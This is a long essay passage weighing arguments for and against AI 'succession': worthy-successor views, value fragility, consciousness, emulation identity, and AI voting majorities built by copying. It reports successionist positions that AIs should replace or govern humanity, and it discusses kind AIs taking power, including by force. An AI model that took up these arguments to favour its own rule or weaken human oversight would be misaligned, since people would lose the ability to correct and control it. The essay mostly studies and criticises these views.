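Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, sets a higher standard for the AI and would give it more power. He defines a "worthy successor", in a passage Torres quotes, as a posthuman AI so capable and morally valuable that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, run the government and decide the future of life. He thinks creating such a being is ultimately the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence. In his view, not every powerful AI would be an acceptable successor. In 2025 he told a *Wired* reporter that his group was not advocating the destruction of humanity and, if anything, wanted AI progress to slow down until it was going in the right direction.

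Faggella's phrase "you would gladly prefer" makes the answer depend on who is asked. An engineer and a farmer might gladly prefer very different successors, and some people would never prefer any. His standard also combines moral value with capability and the ability to survive, so a kind but fragile AI might fail it. On a test of value alone, fragility would matter only if it led to worse lives or a shorter future.

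The idea has drawn interest in the AI industry. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Samuel defines "AI successionists" as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values. She says the view is not fringe. The guest list is weak evidence for that, because people also go to such events out of curiosity or to disagree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, for example, spoke there to say that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.

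Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label is too narrow. Many people in Silicon Valley reject rule by independent AIs but want to become posthuman themselves, which Torres also regards as a plan for human extinction. The two plans are equally bad by the biology test, but under the value test, whether either is good or bad depends on what the resulting minds would be like.

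Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is coming whether people want it or not. He gave a talk on "AI succession" in 2023 and explained why he expects it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide for everyone to stop. He also argues that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't be content with the human level. Over time, he expects the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power, so that power passes to AIs or augmented humans. He thinks people can choose whether to take pride in these successors as offspring or fear them as strangers.

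None of these steps concerns what the successors would value or feel, so the outcome could be terrible even if every step is true. The last step is also doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people don't run most countries and institutions often stop them from trying. Sutton recommends an attitude as well as making a forecast, and that attitude would make sense only if the successors deserved it.

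### Whether most successors would be worthless

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless its rulers had inherited human values in detail and reliably. In his view, human values have many parts, and losing just one could ruin everything. He gives the example of an AI with every human value except the desire for novelty, which might find the best possible experience and repeat it identically until the stars burned out. He has compared the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted.

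This argument doesn't rest on loyalty to the human species. Torres quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to fill the universe with superintelligences that cared about each other, stayed aware of the world and had fun. Torres lists him among the "pro-extinctionists" for this. But the conditions are demanding, and Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence because he expects the AIs people would build to fall short of those conditions. He and Faggella could agree about which successors would be good and still disagree about how likely anyone is to make one.

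Some defenders of succession deny that a superintelligence could have worthless aims. One of them, who writes as Lumpenspace, debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!* (2026). Lumpenspace agreed that a universe of tiny paperclips would have no value, but thought no superintelligence would make one, because that would be boring. Yudkowsky designed his example to answer this reply. People find repetition boring because of how their minds evolved, and an AI might not. Lumpenspace also said that nobody can predict how such an AI would think, which is hard to reconcile with confidence that it will have interesting goals.

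A better reply, which Joe Carlsmith made in a 2024 essay, is that Yudkowsky's argument implies something hardly anyone believes. If small differences in values make a future worthless, then a future run by one's neighbours, whose values differ slightly from one's own, should be nearly worthless too. Perhaps the differences between people are harmless, or people would converge on the same values if they thought for long enough, but then some AIs might also be close enough to converge. Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that a single set of values will control everything. If many different AIs had to share power and compromise, one missing value might do much less damage.

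In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano took a position between these extremes. He wrote that we might be glad if AIs spread through the universe and got what they wanted, either because they wanted what we want or because they were flourishing in their own way and we could be happy for them. He called an AI of the second kind a good successor, and thought some unaligned AIs might qualify. If so, it would help to know which ones, since people who couldn't align an AI in time might still be able to build a good successor.

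But Christiano rejected the intuition that any AI would be an acceptable successor. He thought it came from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations was just as accurate. An optimist pictures our artificial children spreading across the galaxies and making strange art, but one could equally picture an automated PepsiCo doing so in pursuit of some strange version of profit. He didn't claim that either picture was right. He thought the question was hard, and warned that people's sympathy for AIs would be a poor guide, because companies could build AIs that attracted sympathy whether or not they deserved it.

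So generosity towards other kinds of minds, which successionists often appeal to, does little to support their case. A person can believe that silicon minds matter as much as biological ones, that alien pleasures count as much as human ones, and that humans have no special right to the stars, and still think that an AI trained to win customers would make a bad successor. Christiano's objection is about particular AIs and how people will come to make them, so it doesn't rest on the prejudice against kinds of beings that successionists accuse their critics of.

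### Successors who feel nothing

A successor could have good aims but no conscious experience. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation with highly advanced technology but no conscious beings, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Anyone who thinks value depends on experience would consider such a future worthless.

Shiller calls it very reasonable to think that nobody could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious, but he offers a short argument for optimism in a footnote. If artificial parts can do everything that neurons do, an artificial creature could behave just like a person, and there would be "considerable pressure" to think it felt things too. The argument suits brain emulations better than other AIs, which may produce similar behaviour by very different means. A language model, for example, has learned from millions of human descriptions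 of sadness, so its claims to be sad are poor evidence that it is.

Uncertainty about whether AIs are conscious matters more in some futures than in others. If people share the world with AIs that turn out not to be conscious, the people's own lives still have value, and they may discover the mistake. If they have left the world to those AIs, nobody conscious remains. A supporter of succession can reply that every century of delay would prevent vast numbers of happy artificial lives. That loss is real only if the AIs would be conscious, and even then a few centuries is short compared with the trillions of years that Ord has in mind.

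### Taking humanity's side

In 2015, as Samuel recounts, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist", meaning that he favoured his own species over digital life. The insult depends on a comparison with racism. If it is wrong to prefer people of one's own race, it may also be wrong to prefer beings of one's own species.

Bernard Williams, from whom Finneron-Burns borrows her defence of partiality, answered an earlier form of this question in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. In his example, which closely fits the debate about AI, benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens come to Earth, study humanity and conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought that even if their reasoning was good, a human who helped them would have chosen the wrong side, and that the only question left at that point was "Which side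 are you on?"

Williams didn't think favouring humans was like racism. Racists rarely give skin colour alone as a reason, and usually add a false claim about what people of that colour are like. When someone is drowning, "she's a human being" is a reason to help that needs no further claim about her. Critics have replied that a committed racist could also ask which side people are on. Williams's defenders can answer that the aliens propose to get rid of humanity, and that resisting this doesn't permit humans to mistreat anyone. A minority facing removal may also stand together without claiming to be better than its neighbours.

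The example is most persuasive against armed seizure, and it gives people a reason to resist even AIs with wonderful aims. It applies less to Shiller's proposal, in which no outsider decides anything and nobody dies early. A childless person who leaves a house to a friend hasn't betrayed the family, but it is less clear that a whole generation could do the same with the Earth.

In *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander started from the quarrel between Page and Musk and tried to identify what each side had right. He was willing to welcome some successors, but he wanted to know whether they would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals or one enormous mind, and whether they would care about things such as art, science and philosophy. He feared that AIs built to do profitable work might lack all of this. He also thought that good successors should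 not take power by killing, and that people would be right to fight an alien fleet that attacked the Earth even if the aliens had a rich culture.

A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter, would call two of Alexander's questions irrelevant, because a machine's joy matters as much as a painter's even if the machine has no hobbies. Alexander's objection to killing is harder for supporters of the value test to accommodate, because it concerns how the successors arrive. They can plausibly reply that AIs willing to massacre people probably have bad values, but this doesn't cover AIs that regret the killing and do it for a better future. Someone who would still resist those AIs is also relying on the process test.

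Musk seems to have moved towards Page's view. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species whose role is to start the machine that follows it. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as support for replacing humans. Musk did not say in the post whether humans would survive or what the superintelligence would care about, so by the value test the outcome he describes could be either a triumph or a catastrophe.

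### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why some people find succession attractive, setting aside whether the arguments for it are sound. People who work on AI, or whose friends do, often believe that the technology could end very badly, but they also want to think of themselves as good. This conflict is uncomfortable and grows as powerful AI gets closer. Kulveit argues that the discomfort makes people receptive to any story in which AI workers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Successionism fits because it means that a world without humans would not be a disaster to feel guilty about.

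An unflattering explanation of a belief doesn't make the belief false. Kulveit's explanation also covers more moderate beliefs, such as the belief that safety work requires a place at a leading AI company, and some of those may be true. Successionists could explain their opponents' view in a similar way, because evolution would have given humans a strong wish to see their descendants survive whether or not human survival was good for the universe. But the essay does give a reason for caution about who judges the successor. If Faggella's standard is the successor that "you" would gladly prefer, people who are paid to build it, or who need to believe that it will be worthy, are badly placed to say whether it is.

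### Rule by kind AIs

People who otherwise mostly agree can disagree about whether government by kind AIs is a takeover. Christiano would not call it one, because people would have succeeded in building AIs that care about them. Carlsmith would call it a takeover under his 2024 definition, but not a bad one if the future was valuable. The two may therefore agree about how good the outcome is but give opposite answers to a survey question about whether a takeover happened.

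Christiano's definition doesn't count rule by kind AIs as a takeover, yet he says takeover is bad because humanity gives up control over its destiny, which also happens under kind AIs. He might say that AIs that cared about people would let them make their own choices, and so would hand back some power unless people didn't want it. The problem is greater if the kind AIs seize power by force. Read literally, his definition doesn't count that as a takeover either, although Carlsmith would call it a bad takeover because of the method.

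*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says people can have it at one level while lacking it at another. This distinction helps describe what people would lose under a kind AI government. A woman who wants to learn the cello or raise a family could do so, perhaps more easily than now, but if she and everyone she knows wanted to change the direction of civilisation, they could only hope that the AIs agreed.

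This became a public argument in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that AI executives were clashing over whether humans should willingly step aside. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the Axios report described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humans will and should safely hand over authority. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have spoken against giving up human authority. Anthropic disputed the account, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". In his reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei compares rule by AI to autocracy, because autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions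 than democracies make. He doubts that promise, but says that even if it were true, people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.

Amodei rejects the value test as a guide to who should govern, since he would refuse the kind AIs even if they ruled better. Alexander disagrees. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) reports Alexander's view that people with a superintelligence of godlike wisdom and benevolence should ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit, a prospect Zhou finds distressing.

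Alexander's case assumes an AI already known to be benevolent, but real governments would have to decide without knowing that. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies have no better plan than to hand over control and hope, and that the only safer course he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If people could dismiss the AIs whenever they chose, a mistake about the AIs' values would be much less dangerous, but people would still hold the final power and the AIs would be their civil servants.

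## When does an altered or copied human stop being a descendant?

The value test doesn't depend on ancestry, but anyone who uses the descent test has to say which minds descend from human ones. A newly made brain emulation clearly does, under both Carlsmith's wording and Greenblatt's. An emulation that has spent a century editing its own mind is a less clear case, and so is software that imitates a dead woman from her letters. Because descent comes in degrees, a definition of takeover that relies on it has to specify how much is enough.

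Philosophers have long asked what makes someone the same person at two different times, which is a stricter relation than descent. A daughter descends from her mother without being her mother, so an emulation could be a new person and still descend from the person whose brain it copies. Theories of identity still matter, because the case for the descent test rested partly on the claim that people can survive the move to a computer.

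### Bodies, memories and copies

In the best-known thought experiment, from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a traveller on Earth presses a button. A machine then records the exact state of every cell in his body while destroying it, and a second machine on Mars builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller has arrived on Mars or died.

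On a bodily account of identity, a person dies if making an emulation destroys their brain, and the emulation is somebody else with the same memories. Parfit's version, the physical criterion, says that people continue to exist only as long as enough of their brain survives to be the brain of a living person.

On a psychological account, a person persists over time through links of memory, intention, belief and character. Parfit says there is strong connectedness from one day to the next if at least half the usual number of these links hold. A woman of sixty may have few direct links to herself at ten, but an overlapping chain of strong day-to-day connections makes her the same person. Some versions of this account require the chain to have its normal cause, a living brain, so on these the replica is not the traveller. Others accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all, and on these the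 replica is the traveller. A faithful emulation would likewise be the same person as the original, provided it was conscious.

Neither account is generally accepted. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. On a machine like Parfit's, 38 per cent favoured the view that the user survives and 31 per cent the view that the user dies.

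Copies make the problem harder. Chalmers imagines copying Dave's brain into a computer without harming it, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Presumably BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain survives, it is unclear why destroying the brain would turn him into Dave. "Closest-continuer" theories say it would, because they hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The drawback is that DigiDave's identity then depends on what has happened to somebody else.

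Parfit's two criteria exclude branching, since one person can't be identical to two. If engineers destroyed a brain while scanning it and then ran two emulations, the psychological criterion would imply that neither was the original person, although either would have been if it had been the only one. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which both copies would have, rather than identity. Uzquiano explains in *What Matters in Survival* that, on this view, a person can survive as each of two people without being identical to either. Parfit thought that dying and leaving a replica was about as good as ordinary survival.

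This view suits the descent test better than strict identity does. In the emulation coup, a million copies of one general would all continue the general's mind, and it would be strange to say they stopped being human successors once there was more than one. But Parfit's relation gives no rule for dividing what the original owned. Chalmers notes that if both Daves survive, deciding whether they have the same rights is uncomfortable. If each copy had a vote, a candidate could win elections by copying supporters.

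### Where replacement ends

Like Karnofsky, Chalmers imagines surgeons gradually replacing a brain with electronics. In his version, they replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills Dave, and if none does, the silicon Dave is still Dave. A defender of the bodily account could say which operation kills him, or that he survives each one only to a degree and so dies gradually. Chalmers finds gradual death implausible because ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years. He reasons similarly about enhancement. If engineers overhaul a mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage, he thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives, even with a wholly different mental architecture.

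In Parfit's own series of operations, the new parts don't match the old ones. In the first cases, surgeons replace a few of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo, and he wakes up with a new liking for acting. In later cases they replace more cells, and in the last they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo. The person at the start is Parfit and the person at the end plainly isn't, but no single extra cell seems to make the difference. Parfit compares the middle cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later under the same name and rules. If the old rules don't say whether the club can be restarted this way, there is no answer to whether it is the same club, even for someone who knows everything that happened.

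Parfit argues that it would be irrational to regard one case as survival and another as death when the two differ only trivially. People could still draw a line for convenience, but he argues that it would be arbitrary.

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent gives a reason for caution about this. Before anyone understood genetics, people could reasonably have thought that, in doubtful cases, being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as such. Scientists then discovered a further fact, genetic parentage, that many people and courts now care about. Research on consciousness might likewise uncover a further fact about identity, and might even show that an emulation isn't the person it came from. Until researchers find such a fact, the descent test has to work without a natural boundary.

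### A hundred small changes

Suppose an emulated woman makes 100 changes to her own mind, all by choice, and each keeps 99 per cent of what she values at the time. Less than half of her original values remain after the 69th change, and about 37 per cent (0.99<sup>100</sup>) remain after the 100th. If she makes one change per subjective year and runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, all 100 changes take about five weeks of calendar time.

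The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If each change kept 99.9 per cent of her values, about 90 per cent of the originals would remain. The calculation also assumes that old and new values are equally likely to be replaced and that lost values never return. She would keep 99 per cent of her original values if every change revised the same minor taste, but none if every change replaced a different hundredth of them.

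A percentage also treats all values as equally important. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a conversation in which a speaker named Katja says she wouldn't mind a change in which foods she enjoys, but wouldn't want to lose the underlying value of having food she likes. A person could remain recognisable to her friends after losing dozens of tastes, but frighten them if she lost only her concern for other people.

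Each change is small enough that the woman remains strongly connected to her previous self. On the psychological account, she is therefore the same person throughout, even though she ends up with little in common with the woman whose brain was scanned. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity, and she loses her connectedness to the original woman. If descent requires only an unbroken chain, she counts as a descendant no matter how much she changes overall.

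Her approval of each step matters to some extent. People have wide authority over their own characters, and we still consider a man who slowly gives up his parents' religion the same person. Parfit describes one version of the psychological account on which deliberate changes of character preserve continuity, while radical and unwanted changes from direct tampering with the brain break it. All editing of an emulation is direct tampering in a sense, so continuity would have to depend mostly on whether the person wanted the change.

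But the woman who approves the 60th change isn't quite the woman who approved the first. An early change might make her less cautious, so she accepts later ones she would once have refused. She may also never have considered the changes as a whole. She could have asked for advice at the start, but no one could have known what she would eventually want.

As a safeguard, an emulated person could store an unedited copy of herself and have someone wake it after every ten edits to ask whether it accepted the result. The copy's approval would be much better evidence than her own that the original would have endorsed the outcome. Its disapproval would be harder to interpret because it wouldn't have learned what she had, just as a ten-year-old might veto most of what adults care about. Approval at each step therefore seems enough to make her new character her own business, but it doesn't show that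 her rule would still represent the people she came from.

Human values also change across generations, usually without anyone approving the change. In the conversation that Lantz recounts, Hanson argues that wealth has led people to partly abandon the values they adopted when they became farmers. They still accept hierarchy and obedience at work, but outside work they have returned to forager habits such as travel, art and promiscuity. A farmer from 1500 might find today's cities appalling, but the people who live in them are certainly descendants of his species. If people can change that much without choosing to and still count as descendants, it seems unfair to disqualify an emulation for changes it chose.

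Here too, one answer is that human descendants at least share a starting point. Every baby starts with a brain much like those of earlier babies, but emulations could edit that starting point and then copy the result. This answer is a problem for anyone who welcomes engineered successors, because genetic changes can also alter the starting point, though much more slowly.

### Selection without any editing

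A population's values can change even if no individual's do, when some people are copied more than others. In Hanson's emulation economy, employers copy a few exceptional workers. Kent points out that scanning one brain and copying the software N times would probably take fewer resources than scanning N different people.

Suppose that one emulation in a hundred is unusually compliant and tireless, and that employers copy this type 10 per cent more often than the rest in each round of hiring. The compliant type becomes the majority after 49 rounds. After 100 rounds, its ratio to the others has grown by a factor of about 13,800 (1.1<sup>100</sup>), and it makes up more than 99 per cent of the population. Few workers will then ever refuse an order, even though each is a perfect copy of a human being and nobody has edited a mind or told a lie.

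Safety could push selection in a similar direction. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that the first emulation will become superintelligent and ask whom engineers should upload first. They would look for someone passive and averse to conflict, with little interest in power and strong concern for others. They also want this person to value independent thought, which might be hard to combine with passivity. These qualities are sensible in a mind that could become dangerous, but someone who has them might not object when others misused the technology.

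Compliant workers may do most of the work while most of the power stays with whoever gives the orders. Selection could also favour ambitious emulations. If emulations are allowed to buy their own hardware, those that spend everything on more copies of themselves will spread fastest. In both cases the emulations' values start out human, but that is little help in predicting which values will become common.

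### AIs as the children of culture

Some writers deny that descent must pass through a particular brain. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) argued that humans already rely on a growing body of cultural information outside their genes, much of it in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, this culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. Moravec called the machines our "artificial progeny" but also wrote that they would have "usurped" the human race, so he saw the same event as both a succession and a takeover. He thought that any mind hoping for immortality, whether human or artificial in origin, had to "adapt constantly from the inside".

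The idea still has followers in the AI industry. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests they were the last generation who would need to think about biological reproduction, because they could upload themselves instead. This claim is premature, and it confuses uploading with reproduction: an upload might preserve a person who already exists, whereas a child is someone new.

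Hanson makes the boldest version of the argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things such as love, laughter, art and liberty, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they help build. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that fearing them as rivals is an evolutionary mistake.

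He compares the fear to banning anyone from leaving Earth in case people in space eventually outnumber those who stay. He argues that before any space people exist, they are simply some of our future descendants. But he allows that hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than others. This seems to undo the analogy, because anyone who has or wants biological children could expect them to do worse than AIs in an economy run by AIs.

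In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says he uses "descendant" as a technical term from the general theory of selection, meaning any later thing that an earlier thing causes to be similar to it. He accepts that this includes novels, computer viruses and even pebbles knocked along by other pebbles. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and are most likely to spread. AIs that seized power by armed force would do very badly on the third criterion, harm to our other descendants.

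Readers objected that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, and that calling something a descendant gives nobody a reason to care about it. The second objection is stronger. People don't love their grandchildren because a theory of selection classes them as descendants, and what natural selection favours isn't automatically good. Hanson's definition would also count every AI trained on human culture as a descendant, whatever its goals.

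### Predicting a person and wanting what they want

The disagreement with Hanson is partly about what training does. A language model learns to predict human writing, which requires it to represent much about how people think. It can do this without sharing their motives, just as a detective can predict a murderer's next move without wanting to kill anyone. A model also learns to continue the writing of both honest people and swindlers, and it couldn't take on all their motives at once. Later training pushes it towards particular behaviour, often away from the human pattern. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that this later training consistently made models less like people on a set of psychological tests.

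A model that imitates one person is a harder case because it might have inherited that person's motives. Feygin and colleagues distinguish emulation, which copies the inner workings that cause behaviour, from simulation, which copies only the behaviour. A chatbot tuned on somebody's messages is a simulation in this sense.

A digital copy built from a person's answers is often a poor one. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave models people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the resulting "digital twins" with the same people in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.20, which means that one set of answers accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The twins were only modestly more accurate than a model given no information about the individual. Low average error can hide this failure. In *Large Language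 Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models predicting personality scores often stayed near the population average, which is rarely far wrong for anyone but doesn't distinguish one person from another.

Conversation may be easier to copy than answers to a survey. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's personal messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden participants and tried to pick out the researcher. They chose the system over a human friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the researcher over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. In an earlier test that Wellyanto and colleagues review, such imitations did much better with strangers than with acquaintances.

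Newer models may do better at all of this, but a good imitation still wouldn't establish the system's goals. Each round lasted at most ten minutes and concerned an invented emergency, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. A round could reveal a person's humour and favourite words, but not whether the imitation would give up power after losing an election.

Parfit might reply that the cause of a mind doesn't matter if the effect is the same. He compares an emulation-like replica to an artificial eye, which would be as good as a natural one if it gave the same visual experiences. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare respond that causes sometimes matter, as when one person speaks kindly out of love and another only to avoid hurting someone's feelings. An imitation's motives might differ from the original's, which would matter practically as well as sentimentally, because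 people with different motives can act alike for years until circumstances change.

The boundary between imitation and emulation isn't sharp either. Chalmers considers "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a dead person from brain scans, videos, writings and the testimony of friends. Given enough detail, he thinks the AI might in principle recreate something close to the working organisation of the original brain. Such a reconstruction would have a much better claim to descent than a chatbot that imitated the person's way of speaking, even if both gave identical answers.

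### What a line would have to state

A workable definition would have to say which facts make a mind a human successor. These could be its origin, how much it has changed, consent to the changes or its present values. The table applies each criterion separately, assuming that a successor must keep at least half of the original person's values and that "good" present values include concern for other people.

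| Mind | Origin | Degree of change | Consent | Present values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh emulation of a cruel volunteer | Counts | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Kind emulation that chose 100 changes and kept 37% of its values | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Kind emulation whose owner secretly removed its wish to rest | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Kind AI with no human original | Does not count | Does not count | No human original to ask | Counts |

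A rule based on origin is the easiest to check, since a registry could record which scan each emulation came from, but a mind that kept nothing of the scanned person would still pass. A limit on change would exclude that mind, but somebody would have to choose a baseline. A kind emulation of the cruel volunteer may differ enormously from the volunteer but hardly at all from ordinary people. A consent rule would need to specify whether the original must accept the final result or only approve each step. A rule based on present values could ignore ancestry, which would turn the descent test into a version of the value test.

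An arbitrary threshold does little harm in a survey, because forecasters only need to know that everyone is answering the same question. The organisers could stipulate, for example, that an emulation counts as human as long as it keeps half of its original values. A constitution that used the same rule to decide who may govern would allow an emulation that had kept 51 per cent of its values to govern but bar one that had kept 49 per cent, even if the second was the better ruler.

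## Does moral status give AIs a claim to govern?

An AI with no human ancestry fails the descent test, however well it behaves. Some people would still accept it as part of a legitimate future if it has moral status. Barnett's scenario is hard to condemn partly because its ruling AIs are sentient.

Four claims about such AIs are easy to confuse: people can wrong them, the law should give them rights, they should have a political voice, and they may legitimately govern once they are the majority. Each step from one claim to the next needs its own argument.

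### From moral status to majority rule

If an AI can suffer, people can wrong it, and the law has a good reason to forbid cruelty to it. But *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) explains that giving a being moral consideration only means taking its interests into account. Other beings' interests may outweigh its own, so moral consideration alone doesn't guarantee it any particular right.

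In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman similarly tentatively suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons, and they came into existence in different ways. They add that equal status doesn't require equal treatment. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more, and parents may do more for their own children than for strangers.

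The law can also give rights to things that have no moral status. A company can own property and sue, though nobody thinks it feels pain. So an AI's legal rights would not show that it has interests of its own.

Legal rights don't automatically include a vote either. Children have many rights but can't vote, and in most countries foreign residents can own a house but can't vote in national elections. Supporters of a political voice for AIs therefore need a further premise. They could argue that everyone who must obey the law should have a say in making it, or that rights are insecure when other people can repeal them, which seems especially true if the voters profit from the AIs' work. AIs could also have a political voice without a vote. Bostrom and Shulman want the largest AI organisations to appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, somewhat as a court appoints a guardian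 for a child.

The last step, from a voice to majority rule, is the weakest. A vote entitles people to take part, but they will sometimes lose. Majority rule seems fair partly because majorities shift, so today's losers may win next time, and it seems much less fair when one group always wins. In Northern Ireland, unionists governed without interruption from 1921 to 1972, and many nationalists never accepted this as legitimate. Since 1998, some decisions there have needed support from both communities. A permanent AI majority could leave humans in the nationalists' position, even if every AI had full moral status and elections were free of fraud.

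Strong interests don't confer authority either. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from resources than a human can. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten happy digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful case for giving scarce energy to the digital minds. But that wouldn't give them a claim to govern, just as a very sick patient may have the best claim to a hospital's medicine but no claim to run the hospital.

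Bostrom and Shulman think a compromise over resources could satisfy almost everybody. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. To an ordinary human, it might be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because the total resources would be enormous. Under Carlsmith's 2024 definition, which mentions "power or resources", this split would still be an AI takeover if the super-beneficiaries had no human ancestry.

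### One vote for each copy

Democracies can usually ignore how voters are created because raising a person takes about eighteen years, but software can be copied in moments. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

Suppose a million AIs can vote and their number doubles every month, while the human population stays at about 8.3 billion. For simplicity, assume every human can vote too, including babies.

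| Months | Number of AIs | AIs' share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.01% |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.02 billion | 11% |
| 12 | 4.1 billion | 33% |
| 13 | 8.19 billion | 49.7% |
| 14 | 16.4 billion | 66% |

The AIs outnumber humanity after 14 doublings, which take a little over a year. They are a small minority for most of that time, then grow from a ninth of the vote to two-thirds in the last four months. They could decide elections sooner if copies voted alike. When humans split 52 to 48, about 330 million AI votes for the losing side would change the result, and the AIs pass that number in the ninth month.

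The monthly doubling is an assumption, and each copy needs hardware to run on. If doubling took a year, the AIs would need 14 years. But starting with fewer AIs makes little difference, since a thousand AIs would need only ten more doublings to reach a million.

A majority of AI voters wouldn't always mean government by AIs. If a company built ten billion minds to vote for its founder, the founder would be in charge. Copied emulations would raise the same problem, but the descent test would give no reason to object to them.

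*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the decisions people may face if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, describes the same difficulty as a conflict between two reasonable ideas. Digital beings with real moral standing seem to deserve political representation, but one vote per instance would give most power to whichever of them copied themselves fastest, and copying quickly doesn't make a mind wise or kind.

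### What the remedies cost

Governments could license the creation of digital minds, which would prevent anyone from creating large numbers of voters to win an election. Enforcing this would require them to know what was running on every computer powerful enough to hold a mind, including private ones. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector that reports whether it has found a crime and then forgets everything else. Even if that protected privacy, whoever issued the licences would have great influence over the next election.

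Alternatively, all copies of one mind could share a single vote. Bostrom and Shulman think closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, such as those attached to a reputation or to intellectual property, and voting could work similarly. This seems fair for two newly made copies. But after a thousand subjective years apart, they might have less in common than two sisters do, and each could reasonably want its own vote. Legislators would have to decide when a copy had become a separate person. Manufacturers could also evade the rule by making every mind slightly different from the start.

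Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, which would remove much of the reason for making them. But such a limit would penalise a copy for its maker's crime, as inheritance laws once penalised children whose parents weren't married. Bostrom and Shulman accept that this would mean treating beings with the same moral status differently for practical reasons.

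A constitution could instead guarantee humans half the seats in parliament, or a veto, whatever their numbers. This is the most direct protection against being outvoted. But if a million humans eventually shared the world with trillions of AIs that could suffer and hope as humans do, the guarantee would look like a hereditary aristocracy.

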